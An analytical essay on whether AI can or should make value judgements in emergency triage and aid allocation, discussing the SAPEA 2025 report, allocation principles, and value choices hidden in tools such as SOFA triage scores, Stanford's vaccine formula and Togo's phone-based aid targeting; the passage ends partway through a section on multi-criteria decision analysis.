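# Can AI make value judgements in emergencies? Moral agency, abstract values, democratic deliberation and the mandate to allocate

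## What makes a crisis decision a decision about values?

Emergency services, hospitals and aid agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing range of work. Forecasters use machine-learning models to predict storms and floods, analysts use software to find damaged buildings in satellite images, and developers have built tools to help handle emergency calls. Most of this work concerns facts, such as where the water is and which roads are open. But emergencies also force responders to choose whom to help. A hospital with one free ventilator and two patients who need it must pass one of them over. A rescue service with fewer crews than collapsed buildings has the same problem, and so does an aid agency with food for half a district. Triage is the ranking of people for treatment or rescue when responders cannot help everyone at once.

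In December 2025, SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management*, written by a group of researchers for the European Commission, advised against handing such choices to AI. SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies) brings together Europe's academies to supply the Commission with evidence. The report gave four reasons: AI is a doubtful moral agent, it cannot adequately represent abstract values, it cannot take part in democratic deliberation, and it may have no mandate, meaning no rightful authority to decide for others.

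People in this dispute often confuse whether an AI system can judge well with whether it has the right to decide. A hospital visitor with flawless judgement would still have no right to allocate a ward's ventilators, while a health minister with rather poor judgement may have the right to set the rules for allocating them.

### Far-reaching choices in very little time

SAPEA uses "emergency" to mean an imminent and serious situation of a kind that recurs regularly enough for professionals to prepare for it. In a crisis, people perceive a severe threat to a society's fundamental values or functioning and must respond at once, under deep uncertainty. There is no sharp line between the two. A crisis decision is therefore a choice made under severe threat, time pressure and uncertainty, often with irreversible results.

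In ordinary planning, people spend longer on decisions that have wider effects. A city that wants to relocate a hospital or rezone a flood plain may take years over it, with studies, hearings and appeals. In a crisis, equally far-reaching decisions must be made in very little time, a problem researchers in the field call time compression. In early 2020, governments closed schools and borders within days, with a poor understanding of the effects. When Russian gas stopped flowing, European governments turned back to coal despite their climate targets. After an earthquake, officials hurry to rebuild a city as it was, although its old layout may be part of why so much of it collapsed. Waiting for better information does not solve the problem, because people die during the wait.

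Much of the work in those years of ordinary planning is argument about values, including who bears the cost, whose objection counts, and what a community owes to its worst-off members. An emergency leaves less time to argue, but the same questions remain. Decision-makers short of time also tend to concentrate on what is near and immediate and to neglect who gains and who loses later. Their decisions still depend on values, whether through a rule drafted beforehand or through instinct at the bedside. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020), Emanuel, Persad and colleagues argue that doctors in a pandemic cannot avoid setting priorities, and can only choose whether to do so ethically and consistently or to leave it to "a clinician's intuition in the heat of the moment".

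### Principles for sharing what is scarce

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, argue that medicine cannot set priorities by itself, even by appealing to "medical need": "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." A doctor can estimate how long a patient will live after a transplant, but it takes an ethical judgement to decide whether that estimate should count and how to weigh it against age or time on the waiting list. Past committees made such judgements fairly openly. In the 1940s, one gave American soldiers priority over civilians for the new drug penicillin, based on its expected efficacy and how quickly the soldiers could return to duty. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated dialysis machines partly by social worth and number of dependants, and critics attacked them for favouring parents and churchgoers.

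Persad and colleagues group eight candidate principles for allocation under four values. Maximising benefit can mean saving the most lives or the most years of life. Helping the worst off first can mean prioritising the sickest, or the youngest, who have had the least life so far. Prioritising people for their usefulness to others can mean favouring those who will be useful, such as workers who will make the vaccine, or those who already have been, such as past organ donors. Treating people equally can mean using a lottery or a queue.

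These principles conflict in ordinary cases. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients. The ventilator would raise a 30-year-old's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and a 70-year-old's by 60. If they survive, the younger patient has about 50 years ahead and the older has 12. Treating the older patient saves more lives in expectation (0.6 against 0.4), but treating the younger saves more years of life (0.4 × 50 = 20 against 0.6 × 12 = 7.2). A lottery would give each patient an even chance regardless of these figures.

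| Principle | Persad and colleagues | Emanuel and colleagues, for Covid-19 | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | Include | Top priority | The 70-year-old |
| Most life-years | Include | Top priority, but second to lives when time and information are short | The 30-year-old |
| Youngest first | Include, with young adults ahead of infants | Only where it also maximises benefit | The 30-year-old |
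| Sickest first | Exclude | Only where it also maximises benefit | Depends on each patient's chances without it |
| Future usefulness | Include in some public health emergencies | Priority to health workers | Depends on their work |
| Past contribution | Include only for irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses | A tie-breaker for research participants and health workers | Depends on their past |
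| Lottery | Include | Between patients with similar prognoses | Either, at even odds |
| First come, first served | Exclude | Do not use | Whoever arrived first |

The example doesn't give enough information to settle the row on the sickest patient. If treatment would raise the 30-year-old's chance of survival from 50% to 90%, and the 70-year-old's from 10% to 70%, the older patient is sicker and comes first. Other starting points with the same gains could reverse that. Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest first because it gives a liver to the person who is acutely ill today over someone with a progressive disease who may be worse off by the time their own liver fails. They reject queues because wealthy and well-connected people get to the front of them. They accept lotteries in a limited role. Drawing lots between someone who could gain 40 years and someone who could gain four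 months seems wrong to them, but a draw between roughly equal candidates is quick and hard to corrupt.

Both articles conclude that no single principle is enough and that allocators have to combine several. Emanuel and Persad worked on both, but the recommended combinations differ. The 2009 article recommends a "complete lives system", which gives the best chances to people between about 15 and 40, and so would probably favour the 30-year-old. The Covid-19 guidance gives priority to maximising the number of patients who survive with a reasonable life expectancy, and compares length of life only between patients who are similarly likely to survive. Under that guidance, the ventilator goes to the 70-year-old if 60 points against 40 is a real difference and 12 years is a reasonable life expectancy, and deciding whether either condition is met also requires judgement.

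The disagreement over principles would remain even with perfect prediction. Suppose a forecast showed that each patient would certainly live with the ventilator and certainly die without it. Counting lives would then produce a tie, counting life-years would favour the younger patient by 50 to 12, and a lottery would still give even odds. In the original case, an allocator who cares about both lives and years must decide how many years of life matter as much as one life saved. The older patient is ahead by 0.2 lives and the younger by 12.8 years, so the tipping point is 64 years to a life. A rate below 64 favours giving the ventilator to the 30-year-old, and a rate above 64 favours the 70-year-old. Patient data cannot determine which rate to use. Emanuel and colleagues accept that there are many reasonable ways to strike the balance, and ask only that hospitals apply whichever they choose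 consistently.

Prediction still matters once the principle is fixed. An error of a little over 20 percentage points in one survival estimate would change which patient the most-lives rule favours. The life-year ranking is harder to change in this case, because the 70-year-old would need more than 33 remaining years of life to rank first.

Specialists also disagree about the principles themselves. *Standing By Our Principles* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2010), a reply to Kerstein and Bognar, lists three differences: the critics support treating the sickest first, take quality of life into account, and give another basis for putting adolescents before infants. Specialists disagree, too, about how an allocator should carry out a principle. Suppose the 30-year-old is already on the ventilator when the 70-year-old arrives. Emanuel and colleagues hold that doctors may withdraw a ventilator,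 even without the patient's consent, to give it to someone with a better prognosis. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* presents the opposing view, from human rights, that withdrawing treatment from the sickest is wrong whatever the outcome, and notes that several European countries forbid it. The expected lives and life-years are the same whether the machine is idle or in use, but for many people, taking it from a patient is a different choice from assigning an idle one.

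Even a defensible rule can lack legitimacy. Persad and colleagues argue that the public must be able to understand, discuss and revise an allocation system for it to be legitimate. They also insist that a fair procedure cannot by itself guarantee a just result. The distinction between judging well and having the right to decide was therefore part of the ethics of scarcity long before AI was involved.

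### Where AI can enter, and in what form

Models of automation commonly divide a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. SAPEA applies this division to crises, but cautions that the older models assumed a single operator in a stable setting. In a crisis, many people and machines act at once. In the ventilator case, monitors and records supply the information, a doctor or a model uses it to estimate each patient's chance of survival, someone chooses who gets the ventilator, and a nurse connects it. AI could take over any one of these stages and leave the others to people.

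Value judgements can enter a crisis decision well before anyone chooses what to do. Crisis data often consist of proxies, which are measurable substitutes for what responders want to know. A satellite image shows how far a flood has spread but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water, so a team that sends help by flooded area is treating area as a measure of need. The method of analysis matters as much. SAPEA reports a comparison of two ways of ranking the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability, one based on theory and the other using weights derived from the data. Both used the same datasets, but many of the communes that ranked as most vulnerable by one method ranked as least vulnerable by the other. No objective measure of vulnerability exists to check the rankings against, so an agency that picks a method also partly decides who gets aid.

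The final stages can also follow a choice that people made much earlier. Under forecast-based financing, aid money can go out once a forecast crosses an agreed threshold. People made the hard decision months before, when they settled how likely a drought must be to justify spending.

"AI" also covers several kinds of system, which would play different roles in the ventilator case. A predictor estimates something unknown, and would supply only the 40 and the 60. An optimiser searches for the allocation that maximises or minimises an objective function, a formula that scores each allocation. It selects the 70-year-old if the objective is to maximise expected lives, and the 30-year-old if the objective is to maximise life-years. Planners use optimisers to decide, for example, where to put relief hubs, often with several objectives at once, and somebody has to specify those objectives. A third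 kind, the preference model, is meant to learn the objectives from people. Its developers would put many such cases to doctors or citizens and infer from the answers whether the respondents' exchange rate is above or below 64.

A large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can answer and reason in words, can do a rough version of all three jobs and argue for its answer. SAPEA finds that crisis managers increasingly use LLMs for rapid feedback or as a "co-pilot", but it calls the literature on crisis uses sparse and relies on general findings. Two of its concerns are that LLMs make false statements that sound plausible, and that training on human feedback narrows the range of their answers. The narrower range is a problem in crises because the outlying scenario may be the one that happens. Both concerns are about models from 2025 and earlier.

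### The European review and its four claims

The Emergency Response Coordination Centre, the core of the EU's civil protection system, requested the review. The centre, which is part of the Commission's department for humanitarian aid, asked what characteristics, opportunities and risks AI has in crisis preparedness and response, and how to mitigate the risks. It did not ask specifically about moral choices.

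SAPEA answered with a rapid review. Eight experts led by Tina Comes, of the German Aerospace Center and TU Delft, finished it in less than six months, compared with the usual nine to twelve for a full review. They met three times online and ran a targeted search for journal articles and for reports published outside journals. On 6 October 2025 they presented a draft to 17 invited experts at a workshop, which served as peer review, and afterwards added material on where people should not use AI. SAPEA published the review on 11 December 2025.

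The passage that matters here, headed "Where not to use AI", is short. People should not refer morally challenging decisions and trade-offs to an AI tool, the group writes. AI can help with sensing, with collecting and analysing information and with analysing risk, but the step from analysis to decision needs careful thought. The four reasons follow in quick succession:

1. Developers have tried to build artificial moral agents, and the very idea has drawn fundamental criticism.
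2. Crisis decisions involve trade-offs between competing interests and rights, and many of the values at stake are abstract and hard to formalise, so AI cannot adequately represent them.
3. AI cannot engage in democratic deliberation, which is a means of negotiating conflicts between values.
4. It is "questionable whether AI has a mandate to make or support" decisions with so high an impact.

The group suggests the moral operational design domain as a remedy, meaning the set of situations in which a system can operate and morally should.

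The passage does little to test these claims. It cites critics of artificial moral agents for the first reason, but nobody for its conclusions about representation, deliberation and mandate. That is understandable in a rapid review of a very wide field, but it means others will have to argue for those conclusions. The passage also does not distinguish between kinds of system. An optimiser plainly cannot deliberate with anyone, but it is harder to say whether a language model can, since it can at least exchange reasons in words.

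The verdict also varies in strength. The executive summary describes AI as "not yet well-suited" to situations that involve moral choices or trade-offs, while the passage itself uses "cannot". "Not yet" implies that the question should be reconsidered with each new generation of models, but better models would not supply a missing mandate. When the EU's civil protection network, the UCP Knowledge Network, passed the findings on to practitioners in *Do you know how AI can be used in crisis management?*, the message was that AI cannot replace human decision-making.

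The word "support" in the fourth reason is ambiguous, and its two possible readings would rule out very different tools. Read literally, it casts doubt even on the predictor that only reports 40 and 60, since those numbers support the decision. Yet the same group makes it a guiding principle that AI must support humans, and spends much of the review on decision support. Perhaps the word refers only to support for the value choice itself, such as a recommendation about which patient to treat.

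In the same month, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, seven scientists who make policy recommendations within the same advice system, issued its own six-page statement, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025). PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management*, which summarises the whole package of advice, lists recommendations to keep humans at the centre of decision-making, train staff on both AI and non-AI tools, weigh what else the money could buy, and return to the advice in the Group's *Strategic crisis management in the EU* (2022). The advisers also want an inventory of the AI tools that agencies in the member states may already be using, and a formal assessment of the risks of AI tools, covering cybersecurity, resilience and Europe's dependence on outside suppliers. According to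 Academia Europaea's notice for a webinar on the advice, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management*, the assessment should measure what AI adds against the other options. That is the right standard for triage, because the alternative to a flawed tool may be a queue or a tired doctor's guess.

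## Which values are already built into emergency tools?

Hospitals, aid agencies and governments already use tools with value judgements built into them, usually as a setting, a score or a formula. Several of the best-documented examples do not use machine learning, but they are still a good guide to AI tools because the designers of a machine-learning model face the same decisions about what to predict, which proxies to use, where to put the cut-off and how to treat people whose data are missing.

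### Where to set the alarm

Take a tool that estimates each arriving patient's probability of serious illness and alerts a nurse when the estimate is high enough. Someone has to decide what counts as high enough. Call the probability p, the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a missed case C_FN. An alarm does harm only if the patient is not seriously ill, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Silence does harm only if the patient is seriously ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The tool should therefore escalate when

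(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A patient with a 4% chance of serious illness waits under the first threshold and sees a doctor under the second, although the medical estimate is the same. Conversely, a supplier that sets a tool's alarm at 5% has in effect judged a miss to be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there discussed it.

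The derivation assumes that the probabilities are accurate, that correct decisions cost nothing and that the two costs stay fixed. In an emergency, the costs change. A false alarm on a quiet night wastes some of a doctor's time, but when every bay is full it delays someone else who may be seriously ill, so C_FP rises and the threshold should rise with it. A hospital that keeps its ordinary threshold during a surge is relying on an outdated judgement about costs.

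The usual measure of accuracy doesn't help with this choice. In a review of AI and remote triage for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of adults in emergency departments and found an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.874. AUC measures how well a model ranks people. A model with an AUC of 0.874 will give a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 87 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The reviewers would expect a similar new study to find an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92. But two hospitals could run the same model on the same patients, one with the alarm at 1% and the other at 10%, and report the same AUC while sending very different numbers of people to the front of the queue.

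Ashour and El-Banna also projected that, per 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures rest on assumed thresholds and rates of illness, and nobody has observed them in a hospital. Depending on which ends of the ranges go together, there would be between 1.2 (45/38) and 10 (120/12) extra false alarms for each avoided miss. A hospital that rates a miss as 9 times as bad as a false alarm would accept up to 9 extra false alarms per avoided miss, while one that rates it as only twice as bad would accept up to 2. There is also some evidence from actual use. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses using an AI tool identified patients needing critical care more accurately and patients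 moved through the department faster.

Designers sometimes give misses and false alarms the same weight. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) trained a software agent to classify disaster reports and images by giving it +1 for a correct decision, −5 for a wrong one and −1 for asking for more data. The agent loses 5 points whether it calls severe damage slight or slight damage severe. If it has to choose between those two labels, it does best to pick the more likely one, so its threshold for reporting severe damage is 50%. For someone who thinks a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 10%.

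The labels contain further choices. To simplify the task, the researchers merged "minor damage" into "major damage" for satellite images but into "no damage" for drone images, so the same cracked wall could be labelled differently depending on which image was used. They also grouped injured or dead people with missing or found people as "affected individuals", although a rescue team would want to tell them apart. Dcruz and colleagues report that the agent was 38.93% more accurate than people with experience of disasters, but accuracy here means agreement with the merged labels, and the people did not have the models' estimates that the agent received. The system is a research prototype, and changing the penalty for one kind of error from −5 to −50 would be easy, but someone would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

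### Organ failure and the ventilator queue

During Covid-19, many American states wrote or revised crisis standards of care, the official rules that replace normal medical practice when resources run out. Most plans ranked patients for life support by their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. A clinician gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, using blood pressure, blood oxygen, platelet count, level of consciousness, and blood levels of creatinine (for the kidneys) and bilirubin (for the liver). The total runs from 0 to 24, and patients with lower totals come first because they are more likely to survive. Doctors designed the score to monitor intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

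Ranking patients by likely survival is itself a choice, and it differs from ranking them by how much treatment would help. In the earlier example, a ventilator would raise a 30-year-old's chance of survival from 50% to 90% and a 70-year-old's from 10% to 70%. A survival score puts the younger patient first because 90% is higher than 70%, although the ventilator would help the older patient more, adding 60 percentage points rather than 40. The two rankings are guaranteed to agree only when all the patients have the same chance of survival without the ventilator.

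The score also has a problem with calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 14% of the patients it gives a 14% risk of death will die. A model can rank patients well within each group and still be badly calibrated for one group. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, checked the score's calibration on nearly 112,000 intensive-care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They sorted the patients into the priority tiers of three influential triage plans and compared how many Black and White patients died in each tier.

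| Where the plan originated | Scores with top priority | White patients in the top tier who died | Black patients in the top tier who died | Black patients' stays ranked too low in a severe shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 15.6% |
| New York | 0–7 | 5.1% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 6.5% |

For the last column, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, the increase needed for those who qualified to have the same odds of death as the White patients who qualified, after adjusting for hospital. They then counted the stays in which Black patients newly qualified, which came to 2,601 of 16,688 under the Pennsylvania plan. In a real shortage, those patients would have lost their place to White patients with slightly lower scores and no better prospects. The Pennsylvania figure is so much higher because far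 more patients score 6 or 7 than 9 or 10. Whoever set the cut-off therefore unknowingly determined how many people the miscalibration would affect.

Creatinine seems to be part of the problem. It is used as a proxy for kidney function, but its average level is higher in Black patients than in White patients whose kidneys work equally well. Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney score, but 9% higher odds than those with the same platelet score. The study could not establish what caused these differences, and its patients were treated before Covid-19. The pattern extends beyond one score, however. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two rival scores all predicted too many deaths, most notably among African American and Hispanic patients.

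*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,660 patients on life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022, nine in ten of them with Covid-19. Many states had removed age from their triage plans, on guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights, to avoid discriminating against older people. The researchers measured how much accuracy was lost by leaving age out. In the hospitals used to test the models, the SOFA score alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. It predicted 14% for patients over 80, and 31% died. The three score bands from New York's guidelines had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance.

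Adding age raised the AUC from 0.54 for the plain SOFA score to a still modest 0.62. The new formula is 0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA, so ten years of age count as much as 2.6 points of organ failure. A 70-year-old scores 10.4 points higher than a 30-year-old with the same SOFA score, which itself only goes up to 24. Black patients tend to become critically ill younger, so the researchers hoped that including age would also reduce the racial error, and it did slightly. In the test hospitals, 12.0% of life-support episodes among Black patients ended in death, and adding age lowered the prediction from 13.6% to 13.4%. For Hispanic patients, the actual figure was 8.9%, and the prediction fell from 13.2% to 11.9%.

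A state that removes age from triage protects older patients from being penalized for their age, but it also makes predictions of survival somewhat less accurate, which mostly harms young patients. None of the hospitals in the 2025 study ever had to activate its triage plan, so these losses are hypothetical.

### Points for vaccines at Stanford

When Stanford Medicine allocated its first 5,000 Covid-19 vaccine doses in December 2020, only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents were on the list, according to ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). Residents are junior doctors, and they were treating infected patients. The list included higher-ranking doctors who were less likely to catch the virus from patients. One resident said some of these doctors had been video-calling the residents from home.

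Stanford's leaders at first blamed the algorithm. It was a points system written by hand, with no machine learning (Ross and Brodwin, 2020, *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*). Staff earned points for age, for features of their job and under state health guidelines, up to a maximum of 3.48, according to the AI Incident Database. The age points went to people aged 65 and over or 25 and under, which left out most residents. The job points depended on how common Covid-19 was in a person's job and department. Residents rotate between departments and had no fixed "location" to enter, so they got zero points for it, according to the account they gave Palo Alto Online (*Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2020).

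Two design choices account for most of this. First, Stanford had to prioritise preventing either deaths or infections, and Ross and Brodwin infer from the results that it chose to prevent deaths. That is a respectable aim, and it favours older staff. But the formula used a person's normal job as a proxy for exposure, so a 68-year-old clinician who now worked from home kept the same exposure points as someone on the wards. Second, the formula treated a missing location as a zero, which moved the doctor down the queue. Triage teams commonly do the same with SOFA by counting a test that nobody has run as normal, but there a zero moves the patient up the queue.

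Other nearby hospitals allocated vaccines differently. UCSF Medical Center convened doctors, administrators and specialists in ethics and equity, who put everyone working in high-risk areas, including cleaners, into a single group, according to *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, a *San Francisco Chronicle* article in Government Technology. At least one doctor there got an early appointment by lottery. Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital system, never considered an algorithm. Stanford dropped its formula on the evening of the residents' protest, and one protester said that first come, first served replaced it until that day's doses ran out. Persad and colleagues reject that rule for scarce treatments, but the residents did at least get vaccinated.

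### Revenue and phone records as measures of need

In 2020 Congress set aside money for American hospitals and other providers, eventually $178 billion, and left the health department to decide how to share it. Buxbaum (2025) explains in *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* that nearly every hospital received 2% of its past net revenue. The revenue figures were already on file, so the department could send the money quickly. But revenue depends on prices and insurance as well as on how much illness a hospital treats. If two hospitals treated the same number of Covid-19 patients but had revenues of $500 million and $300 million the year before, they would get $10 million and $6 million.

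Kakani and colleagues found that counties with the highest share of Black residents received more relief money per resident, $506 against $380, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, *Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties* (2020). Yet among counties with the same funding, those with the highest share of Black residents had more Covid-19 and hospitals in worse financial shape. Which comparison matters depends on whether fairness means equal money per person or equal money for equal need. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, traces the gap to the use of past revenue as a proxy in *Allocation of CARES Act Funding Across Hospitals* (2020). He explains that Black patients typically get less treatment for the same diagnosis, so the hospitals that care for them earn less, and a formula based on past revenue then pays those hospitals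 less.

The department partly corrected the formula. It added $21 billion for hospitals with many Covid-19 cases and $13 billion for "safety-net" hospitals, which serve many poor patients at low profit. Both funds had sharp cut-offs. A hospital could qualify for the first with at least 161 cases by 10 June 2020, so one with 160 that met none of the other criteria got nothing from that fund. *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021), a study of 2,709 hospitals, reports mixed results for the programme, though hospitals serving communities with a very high share of Black residents did receive meaningfully more. Better targeting may also have achieved less for patients than its designers hoped, because some of what hospitals needed could not be bought. Buxbaum compared 555 hospitals close to the cut-offs and found that the extra relief improved their finances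 but did not detectably change what they spent or the care they provided.

Togo's government had no such figures when it wanted to send emergency cash to its rural poor in 2020. Its last census was nine years old and contained nothing on household wealth. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped it build a substitute, described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). Wealth estimates from satellite images identified the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. The researchers then surveyed a sample of mobile subscribers, trained a model to predict poverty from phone use, and applied it to every subscriber in those cantons. There was enough money for 29% of people there, and it went to those with the lowest predicted wealth.

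In the researchers' simulation, the model missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach. The alternatives open to the government missed between 59% and 78%, and a lottery would have missed about 70%. The worst alternative was the programme's original rule for the capital, which favoured informal occupations and, if applied in the countryside, would have done worse than a lottery. A full register of households would probably have done better than the phone model, but Togo had none and no time to build one.

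The survey could not measure consumption, so the researchers judged who was missed using an index of household characteristics that captures about 48% of the variation in consumption. The model therefore used one proxy for poverty, phone use, to predict another. The survey also covered only people with phones. Aiken and colleagues audited the model for fairness and found that it did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But in 2018 and 2019 only 33% of rural women had a phone, compared with 71% of rural men, and people without access to a phone never got a score. Registering and paying people by phone avoided face-to-face contact during the pandemic, but it probably excluded more women than any error in the model. Registration was another barrier. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, 72% of attempts eventually succeeded, and success took four tries on average.

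The government also defined need as being poor, though it could have defined it as having lost the most. After a flood or a lockdown, the poorest people may not be those who lost the most, and Aiken and colleagues suggest that one could instead train a model to find subscribers whose consumption had fallen furthest. The programme would then use the same phone records to pay different households. Togo made some of its value choices openly, such as paying women 12,250 CFA francs a month and men 10,500 in the programme's first phase.

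### Can people correct a written rule?

Defenders of such tools can fairly reply that we know about these faults because someone wrote the rule down. Miller's team could run three triage plans over old hospital records and count the patients each would have wronged. Nobody can do that with the judgement of a doctor who has never put a weight on kidney function or age. People can also test an explicit score before it harms anyone. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed its staff to ask for their job, age and level of training, and seen at once how few residents would get a dose.

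Correcting an algorithm can also work. Ziad Obermeyer, who worked with Kakani on the hospital money, had earlier studied a widely used hospital algorithm that treated patients' past health spending as a proxy for how sick they were. His team estimated that a repaired version would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to Government Technology. Researchers can find bias in human judgement too, by comparing how patients fare under different doctors, but they can't correct a doctor's reasoning by changing one number.

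Even when a rule can be inspected, someone has to do it. Miller's study of the SOFA problem used records from 2014 and 2015 but came out in June 2021, more than a year after states began revising their plans. Stanford declined to discuss its formula with the *Chronicle*. The journalist Karen Hao told Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents were involved when the hospital chose the formula and that they had no way to give feedback afterwards. Residents told ProPublica that leaders knew of the error on the Tuesday but released the list unchanged on the Thursday. Machine learning makes inspection harder. Anyone can read a points table, but eligibility in Togo was a complex function of how people used their phones, and researchers can only infer a language model's biases in triage from its answers. Outsiders can still audit such systems by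 their results if they can get the data, but the audits go out of date. When the Togo model or its phone records were about 18 months old, the loss in accuracy was nearly as large as the model's advantage over choosing by district.

Such a fault can be repaired in several ways. Miller's team showed that giving Black patients two extra points would equalise the odds of death among those who qualified, which would mean a different cut-off for each race. Adding age to the score would help a little but count against older patients. A hospital could instead reserve some beds for people from disadvantaged areas and rank patients only within each group, an approach that Miller and colleagues also discuss. Each repair would send some ventilators to different patients, and death rates alone cannot show which patients should have them.

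## Can abstract values be written as a formula?

SAPEA's second reason for keeping moral choices away from AI is that the values at stake are abstract and hard to formalise. Formalising them takes three steps, each of which can fail separately: finding a measurable proxy for each value, putting the proxies on one scale, and choosing a rule that combines them into a verdict. Using creatinine to judge Black patients' kidney function failed at the first step. The second step includes deciding how many years of life matter as much as one life. The third step gets less attention but can change the result just as much.

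### Measuring dignity

Suppose the managers of a flood shelter want to protect the dignity of the people staying there. They cannot measure dignity directly, so they might record floor space per person, or the number of lockable toilets or complaints. Each measure is related to dignity, but each can improve while dignity suffers. Managers can increase floor space per person by turning families away, and complaints may fall because people no longer expect anyone to listen.

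According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Ruth Chang, the Professor of Jurisprudence at Oxford, argued in a February 2025 talk that AI designers make a basic mistake when they assume they can replace a value with a non-evaluative quantity and still achieve the value across a wide range of circumstances. One of her examples was a hiring algorithm that looks for CVs like those of current staff and marks down good applicants from different groups. Chang would prefer small, specialised systems that process evaluative facts directly. It is unclear how a machine could identify such a fact without measuring something. But her point about the range of circumstances matters for emergencies, because an agency that picks a proxy in ordinary times can usually check it only against ordinary conditions.

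*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) works out how badly a proxy can fail in a mathematical model. Let f(x) be the true value of a state of the world x, and g(x) the value that the proxy gives it, both on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. The model assumes that training guarantees

Pr[ |g(x) − f(x)| > α ] < β,

which means that the proxy is wrong by more than a tolerance α in less than a fraction β of cases. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.01, the proxy is within 0.05 of the true value more than 99% of the time. However strict the condition is, some proxies will satisfy it and still give their highest score to the worst possible state. That state only has to fall within the remaining 1%, and an optimiser that searches for the highest score will find it. This proves that such proxies exist, which is different from showing that training often produces them. The danger is also greatest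 when a machine searches a huge number of possibilities. A planner who compares three plans by hand would probably notice if the top-scoring one were a disaster.

Danielsen and Roeser (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment of AI's ethical risks*. They argue that human values grow out of human needs, such as the need for relationships with others, and that AI systems cannot reason according to those values because they have no such needs. That may be a reason to doubt that an AI system could care about dignity, but it does not show that dignity cannot be measured well, since a thermometer can measure cold without feeling it. Their criticism of existing risk assessment is more relevant to formulas. They argue that cost-benefit methods are less neutral than they look, because these methods assess actions by their consequences,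 often put a price on human life, and leave out values such as justice and autonomy. A formula would have a similar problem, because any value without a proxy would have a weight of zero.

### Three plans for one flood

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing between options that are good in different ways. In a typical version, analysts score each option on each criterion, rescale the scores, weight them, add them up, and check how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose a relief team has three plans for responding to a flood and two criteria, saving lives and reaching remote villages.

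| Plan | People saved | Remote villages reached | Rescaled scores (people, villages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10% | (1, 0) |
| B | 29 | 46% | (0.45, 0.45) |
| C | 20 | 90% | (0, 1) |

On each measure, the worst plan gets 0 and the best gets 1. B gets (29 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.45 for people and (46 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.45 for villages. Let w be the weight on people saved and 1 − w the weight on villages. Then A scores w, C scores 1 − w, and B scores 0.45 whatever the weights are. Either w or 1 − w must be at least 0.5, so A or C always beats B. B therefore never has the highest weighted sum, although neither A nor C beats it on both measures. B does come first if the rule is to rank plans by the lower of their two scores, which is 0.45 for B and 0 for A and C.

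The team could argue about the weights without noticing that the formula excludes the compromise, B, whatever the weights. There is a case for excluding it. Tossing a coin between A and C would save 30 people and reach 50% of the villages on average, which is better than B on both counts. Over many such floods, a team would also do better by alternating between A and C than by always choosing B. But in any one flood, the coin-tossing team either misses 90% of the villages or saves half as many people as it could have. Someone who wants to avoid both outcomes has a reason to choose B.

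The rule that maximises the lower score also has a weakness, because its result depends on how the analysts rescale. If they instead measure from zero, as a share of 40 people and of all the remote villages, the scores become (1, 0.1) for A, (0.725, 0.46) for B and (0.5, 0.9) for C, and the rule now gives C.

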